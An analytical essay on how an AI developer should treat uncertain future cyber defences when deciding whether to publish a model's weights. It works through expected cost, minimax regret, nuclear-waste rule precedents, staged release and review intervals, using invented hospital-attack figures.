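An AI company can improve its own security, but if it publishes a model's weights, the harm depends on how well everyone else defends themselves for as long as people use the model. One argument holds that a developer in this position should decide as if ordinary organisations' defences will not improve. It has four premises:

- Nobody knows what the defensive baseline will be.
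- The right decision depends on that baseline.
- Relying on an improvement that never comes costs more than ignoring one that does.
- If the improvement doesn't come, nobody can undo the decision in time.

### A worked decision

Suppose a developer must decide in 2026 whether to publish a model that can attack hospital networks (all figures are invented). Publishing carries a 20 per cent chance of attacks that cost $100 million if hospitals are no better defended in 2030 than in 2026, but only a 2 per cent chance if they have hardened their networks by then. The developer could instead keep the weights on its own computers and monitor how people use the model. This would cost $10 million in staff and lost sales and, to keep the example simple, would prevent all losses from these attacks.

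| Expected cost, $ million | Baseline stays at today's level | Hospitals harden |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the safeguards | 20 | 2 |
| Pay for the safeguards | 10 | 10 |

If q is the probability that hospitals harden, then:

expected cost of skipping = 20 × (1 − q) + 2 × q = 20 − 18q

Skipping the safeguards costs less on average than the $10 million they would cost only if q, the probability of hardening, is above 0.56. A developer that wants the lowest expected cost should therefore skip them only if it thinks hardening is somewhat more likely than not. At even odds, skipping costs $11 million on average, slightly more than the safeguards.

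Because the calculation already allows for uncertainty about the baseline, that uncertainty alone does not justify ignoring a possible improvement. Any argument for ignoring it has to rely on the other premises, or on doubt that anyone can give a sensible value for q.

### Testing the premises

The future baseline of ordinary organisations is mostly unknown, since there are no tested forecasts of it. More is known about particular protections, such as the memory-safe code already in Android. But even a rough probability may be hard to justify. The National Academies call cyber risk "non-stochastic", unlike the risks that insurers price from past data. Attackers look for whatever defenders have neglected, so past records are a weaker guide to attacks than to house fires. The National Academies also say that risk assessments can contain hidden correlations, such as a component that many suppliers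 use without knowing it, and can depend on facts that others keep secret. Two careful assessors could easily estimate q at 0.4 and 0.7, which would lead to opposite decisions.

The decision often doesn't depend on the baseline. In the example, the baseline matters only if the safeguards cost between $2 million and $20 million. If they cost less than that, the developer should pay for them whether or not hospitals harden their systems, and if they cost more, it should skip them either way. An assessor should check whether the baseline affects the decision before trying to forecast it.

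The $100 million loss has only a 20 per cent chance of happening, so wrongly skipping the $10 million safeguards costs an extra $10 million on average. Wrongly paying for them costs an extra $8 million, so the two mistakes are nearly equal here. People who argue that relying on an improvement is the costlier mistake tend to compare the full loss with the price of the safeguards, which exaggerates the difference. The gap between the two mistakes would be much wider if the attacks could kill many patients.

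Caution also has drawbacks. The National Academies note that organisations unsure of a system's security may limit what they use it for, and so miss chances to automate work or do new things. If software makers would have used the published model to repair hospital systems, withholding it might cost $15 million instead of $10 million. Skipping the safeguards would then make sense if the probability of hardening were above 0.28. But the National Academies also warn that underestimating attackers' motivation and capability can be disastrous.

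Cases differ most in whether anyone can undo the decision. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, expects people to share open models without safeguards, as they once shared ready-made hacking tools. A developer can't recall those copies, just as a hospital can't recall encrypted records that a spy has already copied. But if a model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can withdraw access within a day.

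Being able to withdraw access helps only if the developer notices the problem. Suppose a survey of hospital security covers each calendar year and comes out the following May. If security starts to decline in January 2027, the developer learns of it in May 2028, 16 months later.

All four premises are therefore most likely to hold when a developer publishes the weights of a model that could do serious harm to trailing organisations. They usually fail when the developer can withdraw a model and closely monitors its effects.

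### Minimax regret

A planner who can't estimate q could use minimax regret, which doesn't require a value for q. Under this rule, the planner chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between the loss from the chosen option and the loss the best option would have produced, given how things turned out.

| Largest regret, $ million | Safeguards cost 10 | Safeguards cost 12 |
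|---|---|---|
| Skip the safeguards, and hospitals don't harden | 10 | 8 |
| Pay for the safeguards, and hospitals harden | 8 | 10 |

Under minimax regret, planners would choose the safeguards at a cost of $10 million and skip them at $12 million. The choice changes at $11 million, which is also the expected cost of skipping them at even odds. With two options and two possible futures, minimax regret always gives the same answer as treating the futures as equally likely. The rule is therefore less cautious than it may sound, and planners who use it to avoid stating a probability are still choosing as if q were 0.5.

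The answer also depends on which futures the planner lists. Suppose she adds one in which hospital security declines and the chance of a loss rises to 30 per cent. If the safeguards cost $12 million, the largest regret from skipping them is then $18 million, so the rule again favours buying them. It also favours buying them if she lists the two futures as "the attacks happen" and "the attacks don't happen", because the largest regret from skipping them is then $88 million. Minimax regret shows how much each mistake could cost, but she needs another way to decide which futures to take seriously.

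### When attackers improve too

The example so far changes only the defences, but the AI progress that helps hospitals find and fix flaws would probably help attackers too. Suppose it raises the chance of a loss at hardened hospitals from 2 to 12 per cent. Even if hospitals were certain to harden, skipping the safeguards would then cost $12 million on average, more than the $10 million the safeguards cost, so no value of q would justify skipping them. The chance of a loss at hospitals that don't harden would presumably rise above 20 per cent too, which would strengthen the case for paying for the safeguards.

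These hospitals are much more secure than before in absolute terms, but most of that gain is lost against the attackers of 2030. This seems a better reason not to rely on future security than uncertainty about the baseline, because planners reach the same answer whether they minimise expected cost or maximum regret. That answer does depend on the size of the effect. If AI progress raised the figure for hardened hospitals only to 5 per cent, a sufficiently confident forecast of hardening could still justify skipping the safeguards.

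### Precedents in nuclear-waste rules

Regulators of nuclear waste have long had to decide how far a safety assessment may count on people in the future. For low-level waste, such as contaminated tools and clothing, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets a limit in 10 CFR 61.59. The rule requires the owner of a closed burial site to control access, monitor the site and manage the funds for this work, but these "institutional controls may not be relied upon for more than 100 years" after the owner takes over the site.

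The NRC's 2024 draft revision of the rules, *Integrated Low-Level Radioactive Waste Disposal*, gives as the reason that such controls may not work for long periods, and people might then move onto the site without knowing about the waste. A regulator can require the owner to keep up the controls for longer, but the safety analysis still can't rely on them after 100 years.

The limit affects how companies bury the waste. According to the regulation, as reproduced on the legal website FindLaw, up to 100 years of controlled access makes it acceptable to bury the two less hazardous classes without special protection against intruders. The next class, Class C, may have to lie about 5 metres deep or behind a barrier that deters intruders for 500 years, and both protections keep working when nobody is looking after the site.

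A different rule, the NRC's *Required characteristics of the reference biosphere* (10 CFR 63.305), applies to Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which the government chose as a site for burying much more dangerous waste. Under this rule, the Department of Energy may not project changes in society or "increases or decreases of human knowledge or technology", and must assume that these stay as they are on the date of its licence application. It must still vary geology, water and climate within cautious but reasonable limits. The Environmental Protection Agency's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *How must DOE take into account the changes that will occur*, has nearly identical wording.

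The Yucca Mountain rule excludes pessimistic guesses about technology as well as optimistic ones. An assessor can't assume that doctors will have cured cancer by the year 3000, or that people will have forgotten how to detect radiation.

A National Academy of Sciences panel that advised the government on the standard for Yucca Mountain acknowledged that there was no scientific basis for predicting where future people would live or how they would act (*National Academy of Sciences Research Council Issues Recommendations on Yucca Mountain*, 1995). Thomas Pigford, a panel member who criticised its approach, said that once calculations had shown very high radiation doses, discussion turned to how the standard would affect the project. If he was right, a second reason to fix assumptions about the future in advance is that it stops assessors from choosing whichever future gives an acceptable result.

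Applying the two rules by analogy to a hospital would give different results. Suppose a hospital security programme has funding until 2028. Under the low-level waste rule, an assessor could count on the programme until 2028 but would have to leave it out after that. Under the Yucca Mountain rule, she would assume that the hospital has exactly the same security in 2030 as it had in 2026.

### Limits of the comparison

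A rule against relying on guards for more than a century doesn't show that an assessor should ignore every security improvement planned for the next four years. The NRC's 2024 draft requires safety analyses to cover 1,000 years, or 10,000 years for sites that take large amounts of long-lived waste, while most hospitals and software companies will still exist in 2030, and some of their plans are already under way.

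A more serious difference is that rock and groundwater, unlike attackers, don't adapt to a repository's design. The National Academy of Sciences' *Yucca Mountain Standards* points out that any such standard assumes the agencies can assess a repository's performance with some confidence, even over periods too long for experiments. Nobody has similar confidence in forecasts about AI-assisted attackers, even over four years.

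Applying the Yucca Mountain rule literally to computer security would mean assuming that neither attackers' nor defenders' technology will change. If attackers kept improving, the resulting estimate of risk in 2030 would be far too low. An assessor can borrow the idea of fixing an assumption in advance, much as OpenAI compares biological risks with the tools available in 2021, but she has to allow for a growing threat.

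Most low-level waste also becomes less dangerous with time. Depleted uranium is an exception, because it slowly decays into other radioactive substances and its hazard increases for a very long time. The NRC's draft applies the 10,000-year period to large amounts of it because an analysis of only 1,000 years would probably miss much of the danger. An AI model with published weights is more like depleted uranium in this respect, because people keep finding better ways to use it.

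The 100-year limit is the more useful precedent for computer security. It lets an assessor count on a protection that depends on people, but only for a stated period, and it does not change the owner's duty to maintain that protection.

### The cost of stacked pessimism

Caution at every step of an assessment can greatly exaggerate the risk. Suppose an assessor multiplies five uncertain quantities, such as the number of attackers and the loss from each attack. For each one, she uses double her best estimate, a figure she thinks has only a 10 per cent chance of being too low. Her result is 32 times what her best estimates would give.

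If the five quantities are independent and follow lognormal distributions, a common choice for quantities that can't be negative, the true figure has only about a one in 500 chance of being that high. A cautious figure, with a 10 per cent chance of being too low, would be about 4.7 times her best estimate. She has overstated it nearly sevenfold, and could take money from a hazard where it would do more good. The exaggeration is smaller if the quantities tend to be high together, as they would if the same AI progress increased several of them.

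The nuclear-waste rules also guard against this. The provision just before the Yucca Mountain rule in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Required characteristics of the reference biosphere* (2012) directs assessors to consider the full range of reasonable values, not only extreme ones, and not to leave out important quantities because they are hard to measure precisely. So the future baseline belongs in the assessment even if the final decision does not rely on an improvement.

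Blanket rules can also be expensive. The NRC explains in its draft that when one set of limits covers many burial sites, the limits have to suit the worst site. It estimates that the revision, which would let sites set limits from their own analyses, would save the industry about $136 million, but that figure doesn't isolate the cost of the 100-year limit. In June 2026 the NRC (2026) formally proposed a similar rule. The main changes listed in Nuclear News' *NRC to issue new Part 61 rules for low-level waste disposal* (2026) don't include one to the 100-year limit.

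An assessor can avoid stacking with a simple sensitivity analysis, in which she uses best estimates for everything else and varies only the baseline to see when the decision changes. In the worked example, she only needs to know whether the probability of hardening is above 0.56. If she thinks it is between 0.1 and 0.4, the developer should pay for the safeguards and she needn't refine her forecast. If her range is 0.4 to 0.7, the decision depends on the forecast, and she should say so.

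### Today's level as a pessimistic assumption

Assuming that security will stay at today's level may not be cautious enough. Organisations patched more slowly in 2025 than in 2024, and the US government has reversed some of its own improvements, so a decline by 2030 is a realistic possibility.

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that security hardens and a 40 per cent chance that it stays at today's level. The expected cost of skipping the safeguards is then $9.2 million, which is less than their price, so the developer skips them. But if half of that 40 per cent should have gone to a decline in security, in which the chance of a loss is 30 per cent, the expected cost rises to $11.2 million and the developer should buy the safeguards. In that case, it made the wrong choice because it treated today's level as the worst case.

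An assessor who does not want to count on security improving should include cases where it gets worse. She should also assess how 2026 defences would fare against the attackers she expects in 2030.

### Deciding in stages

A developer may be able to put off the irreversible step of publishing the weights. Suppose it keeps them private for a year, which costs $3 million of the $10 million total, and a reliable survey then shows whether hospitals are hardening their systems. If they are, the developer publishes the weights and faces an expected loss of $2 million, bringing the total to $5 million. If they aren't, it keeps the safeguards and spends the full $10 million.

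With an even chance of hardening, this plan costs $7.5 million on average, compared with $10 million for safeguards throughout and $11 million for publishing at once. Publishing at once is now the cheapest option only if the probability of hardening is above 0.77, up from 0.56 without the option to wait.

Most of the benefit depends on how accurate the survey is. If it is wrong a quarter of the time, the plan costs $9.75 million on average, only slightly less than keeping the safeguards throughout. Waiting also achieves little if a competitor publishes an equally capable model first. Staging therefore works best when the developer can measure the baseline and others are unlikely to release something similar sooner.

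### Tests for taking credit

The following tests are a synthesis of the evidence and rules discussed so far, not an established standard. They suggest that an irreversible decision should take credit for a future improvement only if:

1. Organisations have already deployed the improvement, or somebody has committed enough money to deploy and maintain it until the date in question. An announcement or a target is not enough.
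2. Somebody can measure it, preferably by its results, such as how many hospitals can restore their records in a drill.
3. It reaches the weakest relevant targets, meaning the weakest ones that the attacker in question would accept. For a ransomware gang these may be the worst-defended hospitals in the country.
4. It would still work against the attackers expected at that date, including any gains they make from the same AI progress.

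The table applies the tests to four improvements. The last is a hypothetical programme that pays for every hospital to keep offline copies of its records and practise restoring them.

| Improvement | Deployed or funded | Measurable | At the weakest relevant targets | Robust to stronger attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe code in Android | Yes | Yes, by counting memory flaws | No, many phones no longer get updates | Largely, for memory flaws only |
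| Free security updates under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act | Partly; main duties start in December 2027 | Partly | No, most older equipment is exempt | Only if owners install fixes before attackers use the flaws |
| AI tools that find flaws in hospital software | Partly | Fixes are easy to count, installations harder | Rarely | Uncertain, as attackers have similar tools |
| Offline copies of records at every hospital | Yes, while the money lasts | Yes, in drills | Yes | Largely for locked files; no help against stolen ones |

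The offline backup programme does best because it limits the damage however the attacker gets in. While the programme has funding, an assessor could lower her estimate of ransomware losses, but not her estimate of how often attackers break in or steal records.

These tests will exclude some improvements that turn out to be real, so a developer that applied them to every decision would often be too cautious. When a decision is easy to reverse, the developer can weigh each possible improvement by its probability. If the decision is hard to reverse, an improvement that fails a test can still appear in the sensitivity analysis, but the case for going ahead should not depend on it.

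### How often to review the assumptions

In a joint statement dated 22 June 2026, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, warned that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years" (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026). ASD's summary, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), attributes this to AI shortening the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation.

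The *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift*, published in full by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, says AI will help defence "over time" but gives no date. It tells leaders to install fixes faster, replace unsupported systems, limit access to important ones and practise their response to a break-in. It adds that leaders must not only have controls but also be confident that they will work in a real incident.

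Schneier writes that security professionals have given the same advice for years, if not decades. He says the recommended measures also came up at a 1998 Senate hearing, where seven members of the hacker group L0pht said they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. He sees the speed of change as new. If many organisations haven't followed this advice since 1998, its new urgency alone isn't enough reason for an assessor to expect them all to follow it by 2030.

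The statement contains no data on how quickly assumptions go out of date, and its purpose is to get executives to act. But two cases fit its warning. AISI's estimate of how fast AI's cyber abilities were growing lasted three months, and the June forecast of vulnerability counts looked much too low by August.

How often a developer should review its assumptions depends on how much error they can absorb and how quickly it can respond:

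time between reviews + time to respond < time until the safety margin runs out

Suppose an assessor thinks a model's safeguards would still be adequate if attackers became four times as capable. If attackers' capability doubles every 4.7 months, as in AISI's faster estimate, the margin lasts 9.4 months. A developer that needs three months to restrict the model would need to review its assumptions at least every 6.4 months. With AISI's earlier estimate of eight months per doubling, it could review them every 13 months. The doubling time is uncertain, so the shorter interval is safer. These intervals are only a rough guide, because AISI measures task length, not how often real attacks succeed.

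Assumptions also need to be reviewed at different intervals. Hospitals replace their equipment over many years, so an annual count of unsupported machines is probably enough. Attackers' abilities can change with each major AI model, so the assessor should reconsider those abilities after each major release. Some events should prompt an immediate review, such as the end of funding for a programme that the assessment relies on.

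Assumptions that stay in place for decades can become outdated, as happened with the nuclear-waste rules. The NRC set its limits for low-level waste in 1982, using a survey of the wastes it expected companies to bury up to 2000. It did not foresee the large amounts of depleted uranium that companies later wanted to bury. Its 2024 draft would require operators to re-evaluate their safety analyses periodically.

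A review can't help much after an irreversible decision. If a developer publishes a model's weights and finds six months later that hospitals are less secure than it assumed, it can warn them but can't withdraw the model. It should therefore publish the weights only if the risk would be acceptable at every level of security it considers plausible for the years people will use the model.
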